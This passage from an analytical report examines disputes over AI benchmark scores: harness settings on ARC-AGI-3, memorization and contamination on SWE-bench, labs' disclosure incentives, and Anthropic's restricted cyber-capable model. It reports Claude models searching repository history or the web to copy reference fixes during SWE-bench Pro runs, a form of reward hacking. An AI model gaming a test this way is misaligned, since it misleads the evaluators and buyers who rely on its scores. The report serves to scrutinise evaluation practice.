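A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level, and a level it never finishes scores zero. A model that uses fewer actions than the human gets a little extra credit, up to a cap. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15.

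A model's score can therefore differ from the percentage of games it wins. A model that matched the human on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. One that finished all five levels with twice the human number of actions would score 25%. The average human tester scored below 100%, since many testers were slower than the median or failed to finish. OpenAI estimated the average at 48% from ARC Prize's game logs.

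The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games for official scores. It sends these to the labs' models over the internet, under agreements that the labs will not keep the data. It reserves another 55 for a competition and shows them to very few people. Much of the confusion came from comparing scores on the public games with scores on the semi-private ones.

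### A deliberately plain harness

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". To keep information for later turns, a model had to write it into its reply.

ARC Prize chose this setup because a harness can supply much of the strategy a model would otherwise have to work out. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the full public set. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one. In another, it scored 0% both ways. These results showed that the model could read the grids and control the game once someone had supplied a suitable strategy, but that the strategy did not carry over to an unfamiliar game. To make the same point, ARC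 Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

But a plain harness can still suit some models better than others. In a June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini had not been "thinking out loud" in their replies. They returned only a move, such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes to use on the next turn, while other labs' models did write notes. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to make explicit that the reply would carry forward, but it did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The original instructions, though identical for all models, had put two labs at a disadvantage for more than two months.

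### Retained reasoning and compaction

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, a record at the time. On July 24 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize credited the jump to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Five days later OpenAI published its own investigation.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reviewed Sol's attempts to see why it played so badly. They took the idea from ARC Prize, which had examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Like ARC Prize, they saw a model that thought for a long time about each move but made little progress. They traced much of Sol's poor play to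 two features of the harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol thinks in messages hidden from the user, then sends a short reply. Suppose it works out on its twelfth move that pushing the blue block also moves the orange one. If its reply contains only the next move, then on the next turn it receives the new grid and a list of past moves but not the discovery, and it has to work out the game again. With retained reasoning, the private messages stay in the conversation and the model can build on them.

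The second feature was how the system handled a conversation that grew too long. The official harness used "rolling truncation", which dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell that limit leaves room for about 42 grids. ARC Prize mentions one level that takes a person about 50 actions, and on a level like that the model would no longer have access to its first moves before it could finish. Compaction instead summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary, which loses detail but can keep what the model has learned.

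OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with both settings on. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Each public game is worth four points, so the 25-point gain equals more than six perfect games and is unlikely to be luck. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so readers can't tell which one mattered more. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI recommended that anyone comparing models use them.

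### Whether Sol had beaten Opus 5

OpenAI compared Sol only with itself and with human testers. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* went further, and the article set 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. These were the four scores in circulation:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
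| Claude Opus 5 | High | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |

The 38.3% and 30.2% scores cannot be compared. They come from different games and harnesses, and the two models ran at different effort settings because ARC Prize had too little time before the launch to run Opus 5 at maximum effort. The valid comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, since the model and the games were the same. Comparing 38.3% with 7.8% is also wrong, and makes a threefold improvement look almost fivefold.

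It is unclear whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private games with the new settings. With the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was 5.5 points below its public score, or 58% of it. If that ratio held, Sol's public score of 38.3% with the new settings would imply a semi-private score of about 22%, well behind Opus 5. If the 5.5-point gap held instead, Sol would have scored about 33%, slightly ahead of Opus 5. Both estimates are guesses, and Opus 5 might also have gained from better settings.

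It isn't even clear which of the two sets is harder. ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier, and the results for Sol and for Claude Opus 4.8 (4.9% on the public games, about 1.5% on the others) fit that. But ARC Prize's current testing policy states, without explaining the reversal, that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher.

The Decoder also raised the possibility, without confirming it, that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older connection that lacked features Anthropic's equivalent already offered. If so, the July scores of 7.8% and 30.2% were not a like-for-like comparison either, even though they came from the same games and nominally the same harness.

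### Where ARC Prize drew the line

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. General settings were acceptable if the lab had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. He conceded that letting each lab use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had already repeatedly discussed how best to test OpenAI's models, compaction in particular.

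OpenAI's two settings pass this test fairly easily, but a harness called Schema does not. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games with Schema, and about 13% and 38% on the same games with other software around it. Selection raised the Schema score somewhat, because Zeng and colleagues reran at higher effort any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but this can't account for most of the difference.

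Chollet's distinction does not cover training. A lab could leave the harness unchanged and train its model on thousands of similar games, and the result would look like general ability. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public and had not explained the improvement. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5, although it had clearly beaten Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on this genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning and that a poor result on one unusual game might be an exception. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

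The same suspicion could apply to any model developed since March, including OpenAI's. Google's Gemini 3 had already used an earlier ARC test's code for colours while solving one of that test's puzzles, although the prompt had not supplied the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, whether or not Google intended it.

### Astra in both harnesses

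OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and ARC Prize published two sets of results for it the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two test setups, called harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every lab, and under it the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features each lab has built for managing long conversations, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. All scores below are for the semi-private games, and costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

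| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Effort hardly changes the score with the adapter. One game is worth 1.8 points and ARC Prize runs each test once, so the order of the six adapter scores may be mostly due to chance. The table also suggests an innocent explanation for one of the changes to OpenAI's launch figures. The 98.6% in the advance draft is the score at maximum effort, and the published figure matches the slightly better run at high effort.

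Reasoning effort strongly affects scores in the Standard harness, yet Astra scored twice as high with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this. Perhaps a model with reasoning off works through the problem in its reply, which the Standard harness preserves, while a model at low effort reasons briefly in private and then loses that reasoning. If so, the Standard score partly reflects where a model reasons as well as how well it reasons.

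The adapter runs were cheaper at every level of effort. They still cost more than $300 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's policy sets for a single run.

In the opening paragraph of its launch post, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and left out its 62.7% score on the Standard harness. Many news reports then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) objected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that this comparison mixes two harnesses, and admitted that The Next Web, which published the article, had made it too. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

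Constantin also pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at full reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. This doesn't support the headline, because Sol used the same two features in July and scored only 38.3%, on what were then supposed to be the easier games. Astra scored far higher than that without them. The 99.9% score required both the model and the harness.

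### The November scores

By November, which lab came first depended on the test setup. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra as 100% with the setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports that the perfect score required a provider adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

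ARC Prize appears to have run Fable 5.2 with an adapter as well. The table in its *Results* lists the model at 97.72%, almost 19 points above its standard score, and a different harness is by far the most likely reason. Anthropic therefore leads by 8.7 points on the Standard harness, and OpenAI leads by 2.3 points with adapters. The second gap equals little more than one game.

That table prints one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness, although ARC Prize promised in September to label each condition clearly. ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page explains that scores may come from either harness. But in the table, Opus 5's 30.16% is in the same column as Fable 5.2's 97.72%, and a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to four months of progress at Anthropic. The table also lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%, without showing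 whether an adapter would have helped either model.

### Which score is the fair one

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that every lab faces the same conditions, so a difference in scores can't come from one lab having better software around its model. ARC Prize also wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It thinks a system with that ability should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The adapter also relies on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so outsiders know less about what the model carries from one move to the next.

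OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions in which it neither trains nor sells them. The comparison with people supports this argument. ARC Prize's policy aims to put humans and machines through the same procedure, but human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, while the models lost their reasoning after each move. Identical treatment had already put some models at a disadvantage once before, when the original prompt left GPT and Gemini without notes.

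The adapter score is the better guide both to what a customer will get and to safety, because anyone who misuses a model will switch on the settings that make it work best. A lab that judged Sol's ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from the 7.8% score would have badly underestimated it. The Standard score is better for comparing how well models manage with nothing but their own notes, but it is a weak basis for calling one lab's product more capable than another's. Adapter scores for both models are a fairer basis, provided that each lab had a similar chance to choose its settings. OpenAI was entitled to advertise 99.9%, but it should have printed 62.7% next to it, as ARC Prize did.

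### Why this dispute ended well

OpenAI's complaint was specific enough to test. OpenAI named two settings, ran the same model on the same games with and without them, and published both scores. In the OSWorld dispute that same September, OpenAI and Anthropic changed several things at once, so readers could not separate the effects.

ARC Prize had made that kind of complaint possible. It published replays, so OpenAI's staff could watch the model lose track of a game instead of guessing why it scored low. They could also experiment on the public games. The harness is open source, and ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how anyone with the necessary accounts can run it and produce a scorecard. ARC Prize later ran Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games, which OpenAI could not have used to tune its settings, and again found a large gap between them.

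It also helped that neither competitor made the decision. If Anthropic had run the benchmark, it would have lost a lead by conceding anything to OpenAI, and any refusal would have looked self-interested. ARC Prize could acknowledge that OpenAI had a point, keep its own harness and publish both results. AI labs are among ARC Prize's donors, so it is not wholly independent of the companies it tests. Under its policy, it must disclose donations, sponsors have no say over testing or publication, and staff with an interest in a lab must step back from decisions about that lab. Three outside academics review the policy, but not individual results.

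The new rule did not settle the comparison that prompted the dispute. ARC Prize's results table still lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%, and has no adapter score for either model.

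## What happens when a rival quotes a lab's own admission

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 with a score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. In a footnote, it disclosed signs that the model had memorized some of the answers. A week later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%. OpenAI published both scores with an asterisk noting the signs of memorization, but published no such check of its own model. If these disclosures mainly help competitors cast doubt on a lab's results, labs have a reason to stop making them.

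### How test answers reach a model

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The model can then pass by recalling an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

SWE-bench is especially exposed. Its designers take a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the model a description of the problem. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. The programmers' fix, known as the gold patch, usually stays online in the same places where labs collect training data.

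Labs try to delete test material before training, but they mostly catch close copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) deals with reworded duplicates, which this deletion misses. Sometimes even exact copies get through. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about reading scientific charts, in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. To see whether this had inflated the score, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions to change the right answer, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, as did the OpenAI and Google models Anthropic tested, so memorization probably contributed little. Anthropic couldn't easily rewrite MMMU-Pro, another test with images, and left that score out of the system card.

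### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, in August 2024, and labs soon quoted it in most launches. In February 2026, OpenAI told them to stop quoting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer could fix the bug and still fail the tests.

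Flaws like this make contamination help a model more, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply the name. OpenAI noticed this effect in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, and the model recalled roughly which software version had introduced it.

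OpenAI then tested directly for memorized answers. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem and had it prompt three other models for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced an exact gold patch from a snippet of the problem description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem from its ID number alone.

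This is good evidence that all three companies had trained on some of the test. We can't tell from it which company gained most, because OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model could reproduce or how this affected its score. OpenAI also implicated its own model, which makes the finding more credible than if it had accused only its competitors.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built Pro from public projects with restrictive licences and some private code to make contamination less likely, according to Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* advertises the benchmark as a test of "true generalization over memorization". But two months before the asterisk, OpenAI had already found some contamination in Pro too, though the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch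 from memory.

### How a memorization screen works

A memorization screen runs after the test and looks for answers the model recalled. Anthropic described its method in the Mythos Preview card in April. A Claude model, acting as auditor, compares each submitted patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the submitted patch came from memory. A match means little if the bug has only one sensible fix, so Anthropic tells the auditor to disregard it. Comments with the same unusual wording, or helper functions with the same names, are much stronger evidence. A simpler program separately checks for copied comments.

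Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious problems. If any model's attempt at a problem looked memorized, Anthropic removed that problem for every model, so that all were scored on the same set. The result depends on how strongly the auditor must suspect memorization before a problem is removed. At a cut-off of 0.7, Anthropic removed between 8% and 15% of each SWE-bench test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Pro the lead had been 24.4 points (77.8% against 53.4%), so at least 20.9 remained. Anthropic repeated the calculation for the full range of cut-offs and published the results as a chart, without a table of filtered scores. It concluded that memorization did not explain Mythos Preview's improvement.

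That conclusion is reasonable for a lead of more than 20 points, but the screen can miss cases where a model has memorized the idea behind a fix and writes it in different words. Anthropic calls the method approximate and reports a pattern that suggests real memorization. When it put the flagged problems back, the two older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Those problems were harder than average for the older models, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of them.

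Outsiders can make a rough check using OpenAI's audit of Verified, which found 82 flawed problems among the 500 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 problems per run and must have passed more than 50 of the 82. Memorization could explain this. But OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 did not solve reliably, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what an unfair test requires.

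Outsiders can test for memorization without comparing patches. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* describes two tests that withhold information a programmer would need. In one, the model gets only a bug's description and has to name the file containing the bug. In the other, it gets only the description and the surrounding file, and has to reproduce the correct function. A model that does much better on these tests with SWE-bench than with comparable unfamiliar projects is probably relying on memorization.

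### The asterisk

Anthropic was much briefer about Opus 4.7. It wrote at the bottom of the launch post that its "memorization screens flag a subset of problems in these SWE-bench evals". It added that Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 "holds" without those problems. It did not give the number of flagged problems or a filtered score.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) left SWE-bench Pro out of the main table near the top, where GPT-5.5 leads in all seven rows that include a score for Opus 4.7. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is in the full results at the end, where Opus 4.7 leads in eight rows. In between, OpenAI mentions GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro in a paragraph about coding, but doesn't mention that Opus 4.7 scored higher.

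OpenAI used the asterisk to cite "evidence of memorization", the words Buntz quotes. It attached the asterisk to the benchmark's name, not to Claude's score, so read literally it covered all four models in the row, including GPT-5.5. That was a fair warning, given what OpenAI had found in February. But a reader who knew about the admission in Anthropic's footnote would naturally connect it to the asterisk and discount Claude's score.

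| Model | SWE-bench Pro | What the lab published about memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | Method, chart of filtered scores, effect on its lead over Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | A footnote, with no filtered score |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | An asterisk on the row, with no screen of GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI also applied the warning unevenly, attaching it only to a row that GPT-5.5 lost. Anthropic had reported possible memorization on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and according to Buntz it put the upper bound at 15.1%. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp by 84.4% to 79.3%, and OpenAI printed that row without an asterisk. OpenAI also left the asterisk off MMMU-Pro, which Anthropic had dropped because so many of the test's images were in its training data. OpenAI may simply have relied on its own research, which had covered SWE-bench.

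### Whether the lead was real

*Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a short blog post by ddxgz, criticizes Anthropic for keeping the 64.3% headline score without showing what remained after the exclusions, and OpenAI for not disclosing whether GPT-5.5 showed the same signs. The post also says that Opus 4.7's margin "is NOT real", which goes further than the evidence.

The missing figures could reverse Anthropic's lead or widen it. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 problems, of which Opus 4.7 solved about 470 and GPT-5.5 about 428. Suppose a screen removed 110 problems, or 15%, the largest share that Anthropic's 0.7 cut-off removed from any of the three tests for Mythos Preview. In the worst case for Anthropic, Opus 4.7 had solved all 110, and it would score 360 out of the remaining 621, or 58.0%. If GPT-5.5 had solved 66 of the 110, it would score 58.3%, and OpenAI would be narrowly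 ahead. If GPT-5.5 had also solved all 110, perhaps because it had memorized them too, it would score 51.2%, and Anthropic's lead would grow to almost seven points.

Anthropic's assurance about Opus 4.6 concerns the improvement from one Claude model to the next, so it can't settle how Claude compares with GPT. A buyer choosing between the two needs both companies' results on the same remaining problems.

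### Copying the answer during the test

A month later, Datacurve published evidence that Claude had another way to get the answers. Datacurve, a startup, had built a competing benchmark called DeepSWE and stood to gain from showing that SWE-bench Pro was defective. It took 30 random problems from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each problem. A judge model then reviewed the patches. According to VentureBeat, the review found that SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

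The judge also marked some attempts as cheating. SWE-bench Pro gives the model a copy of the project with its full history, including the later fix. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 searched that history and copied the fix in more than 12% of attempts. Copied fixes accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's successes. Google's models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. VentureBeat's article includes no reply from Anthropic.

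Anthropic's screen might not distinguish copying a fix from memorizing it, since it compares the finished patch with the gold patch and would find a match either way. Discounting every copied success would lower Opus 4.7's score from 64.3% to about 53%, well below GPT-5.5's. That is too harsh, because Claude could probably have solved some of those problems without copying, but its lead disappears if it would have failed about half of them. The 18% copying rate is also based on roughly 11 of 60 successful attempts, as judged by a model, and Anthropic may have run the test with a different setup from Datacurve's.

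On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Opus 4.7 scored 54%. With 113 tasks, a 16-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Closing off the project history is only one possible reason for the reversal. DeepSWE's tasks also require more than five times as much code, and Datacurve made every model edit files through the command line instead of with the editing tools its developer had trained it to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a hint of contamination, but a small model might score zero because the work is much harder.

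Datacurve has a commercial interest, but it released its tasks, its harness and the records of every attempt, so others can check the work. Scale AI has an interest too, since it sells evaluation services to labs whose models it ranks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor later audited Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and found that in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix from the project history or the web. The model's score dropped sharply once Cursor blocked both. Cursor sells a coding tool and so has reasons to publicize weak benchmarks, but it and Datacurve found the same mechanism.

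OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test it had previously recommended, are broken. With that many bad tasks, a 5.7-point difference was never strong evidence that either model was better at programming, regardless of what the asterisk meant.

### Why silence should count against a lab

Economists have argued that honest sellers need not fear disclosure. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it for free. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Buyers who understand this will wonder why a seller stays silent.

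Suppose that memorized answers account for 0 points of one lab's benchmark score, 10 points of another's and 20 points of a third's. Readers know these three figures but not which lab each belongs to, so they subtract the number of memorized points they expect from each score. If all three labs stay silent, readers take 10 points off each. The clean lab can avoid this deduction by publishing the results of its screen for memorized answers, so it does. Readers then know that the two silent labs have 10 and 20 memorized points, and they take 15 off each. The lab with 10 therefore does better by publishing too. Readers take the full 20 points off the last lab, as they would if it had disclosed the figure itself. Economists call this unraveling. By this reasoning, readers should have marked OpenAI down more for its silence about GPT-5.5 than they marked Anthropic down for its footnote.

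The argument depends on readers knowing that each lab has run a screen. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that people can withhold bad news when others don't know whether they have any news. Suppose three of six labs have run a screen and found 0, 10 and 20 points of contamination. The other three have not run one, can't prove that they haven't, and average 10 points. The labs that found 0 and 10 publish. The four silent labs average (3 × 10 + 20) / 4 = 12.5 points, so readers take that much off each one's score. The lab that found 20 loses 7.5 fewer points than it would by publishing, so it will stay silent for as long as readers think it may not have run a screen.

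A lab in this position also has a reason not to run a screen, because a lab that never runs one can truthfully report that it has found nothing. If it does run one and others find out, staying silent about the results is damaging.

Inattentive readers further weaken the incentive to disclose. If some readers treat a silent lab as clean and deduct nothing from its score, the average deduction for silence falls below 10 points once they make up more than a fifth of the audience (12.5 × 0.8 = 10). The lab with 10 points of contamination would then do better to keep quiet. A competitor's asterisk adds to the pressure to stay silent, because it repeats in a widely read table an admission that few people would have found in a footnote.

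### When rivals can replace skeptical readers

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, makes the best theoretical case for letting competitors police one another. The decision-maker in their model takes evidence at face value, so a single self-interested seller can easily mislead them by leaving things out. A competitor who knows the same facts will supply whatever the seller omitted, as long as doing so helps its own case. If the competitor goes too far, the seller will produce the evidence that corrects it. The decision-maker learns the truth even though both parties are selfish and the decision-maker is not at all skeptical.

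The conditions are demanding. Both parties must know the relevant facts and be able to prove them. Their interests must also conflict enough that at least one of them would gain by correcting any mistake the decision-maker is about to make.

AI labs meet some of these conditions. Anyone can pay to use Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, run it on SWE-bench Pro's public problems, and compare its patches with the gold patches. OpenAI had probed Opus 4.5 in much the same way in February. But neither lab can inspect the other's training data or see the unpublished runs behind a score. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so OpenAI could not have repeated the screen.

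Labs also sometimes share an interest in leaving contamination unexposed. If it raises every lab's score by a similar amount, exposing it makes all their products look worse and helps none overtake the others. OpenAI's February paper is an exception, since it discredited a test on which OpenAI's own models scored well. OpenAI may have had less to lose than a year earlier because progress on the test had slowed, though the top score had still risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

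### Was candor punished, and was silence?

Readers did hold OpenAI's silence against it when they could tell that it had something to report. Kan and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, noticed that OpenAI had published few benchmarks for GPT-5.4 and no comparison with Anthropic's models, and inferred that GPT-5.4 would have lost badly to Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.5 came out, they saw that SWE-bench Pro was missing from the main table. OpenAI had recommended the test only two months before, so it had presumably run it. They looked for the score, found it at the bottom of the page, and published the result under a heading about "sneaky" reporting. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on this kind of reaction, which embarrassed OpenAI more than a plain row in the main table would have.

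The missing memorization screen drew a milder response. Kan and colleagues, who had examined the table closely enough to find the buried row, didn't complain that OpenAI had published no screen. Buntz noted its absence in a footnote. The blogger ddxgz warned readers not to assume that GPT-5.5 was clean, but did not conclude that it was contaminated. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had screened the model. This is the uncertainty in Dye's account, and because of it OpenAI's silence did it little harm.

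Anthropic's candor had mixed results. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis of Mythos Preview, puts the model about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but qualifies the finding because of possible memorization. This was the model's best result in the analysis, and Anthropic had supplied much of the reason to doubt it. But Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* praised Anthropic's contamination analysis for its rare openness, and Buntz cited it as evidence that the model was still ahead. Vellum sells software for building AI products, so its praise counts for less than an independent reviewer's would.

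The amount of detail seems to have mattered. Readers of the Mythos Preview card could see the method, the share of problems removed and the effect on the lead, and some trusted the score more as a result. The Opus 4.7 footnote contained the admission without the evidence, and ddxgz attacked it for that. Anthropic published this shorter account a week before OpenAI's asterisk appeared, so the asterisk can't be why it was shorter. The damage was limited in any case, as Kan and colleagues took the 64.3% at face value and reported that Opus 4.7 had beaten GPT-5.5 comfortably.

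These reactions come from a few commentators who read footnotes, whether for work or out of interest. Ordinary customers may judge differently, since they are more likely to see one table and remember which lab came first. If most customers are like that, the calculation about inattentive readers applies, and candor hurts a lab more than the commentators' reactions suggest.

This case offers disappointing evidence about how well rivals check each other. OpenAI had the money, the expertise and access to Opus 4.7, but its launch post added nothing to what Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI never mentioned the copying from project histories, which Datacurve found and which would have served OpenAI's interests far better than the asterisk did. Quoting a competitor's admission is easy, while a proper check takes work and may turn up something awkward about the checker's own model. A lab that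 expects rivals to quote its admissions without checking its results will see each honest footnote as a risk.

Rivalry worked better in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, where OpenAI ran an experiment and published the results with and without its preferred settings. Here, it could have run both models through the same screen and published both filtered scores. Anthropic could have done the same with GPT-5.5 the following week. If every lab had to publish a screen, none could use not having looked as an excuse, and saying nothing would no longer give a lab most of the advantage it gave OpenAI.

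## Disputes over whether a model is dangerous

Competitors can check a coding score by buying access to the model and rerunning the test, but they usually can't check a claim about dangerous abilities this way, because a lab that thinks its model is dangerous restricts who may use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing".

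The charge can mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that it used a real danger to promote itself. Outside testers have since produced good evidence about whether Anthropic exaggerated, but almost none about whether it used the danger for promotion. Labs can also understate danger, which is harder to notice because it involves no announcement.

### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's claim that the model, when told to, found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws was 27 years old. Anthropic also reported that its engineers with no security training left the model working overnight and had a complete attack by morning. The company said it had found thousands of other serious flaws.

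Anthropic withheld the model from the public. It also withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's developers had not yet fixed them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies and open-source developers so they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building attacks was a primary reason for the restriction.

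Readers therefore had to take most of the claims on trust, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some were difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of their unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic later releases a finding, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had already written it in April, but not to judge whether the flaw is serious.

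Anthropic hired experts to check the model's severity ratings. They reviewed 198 of its bug reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. Anthropic estimated that, if this rate held, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. That assumption is questionable, because Anthropic's procedure was to send reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

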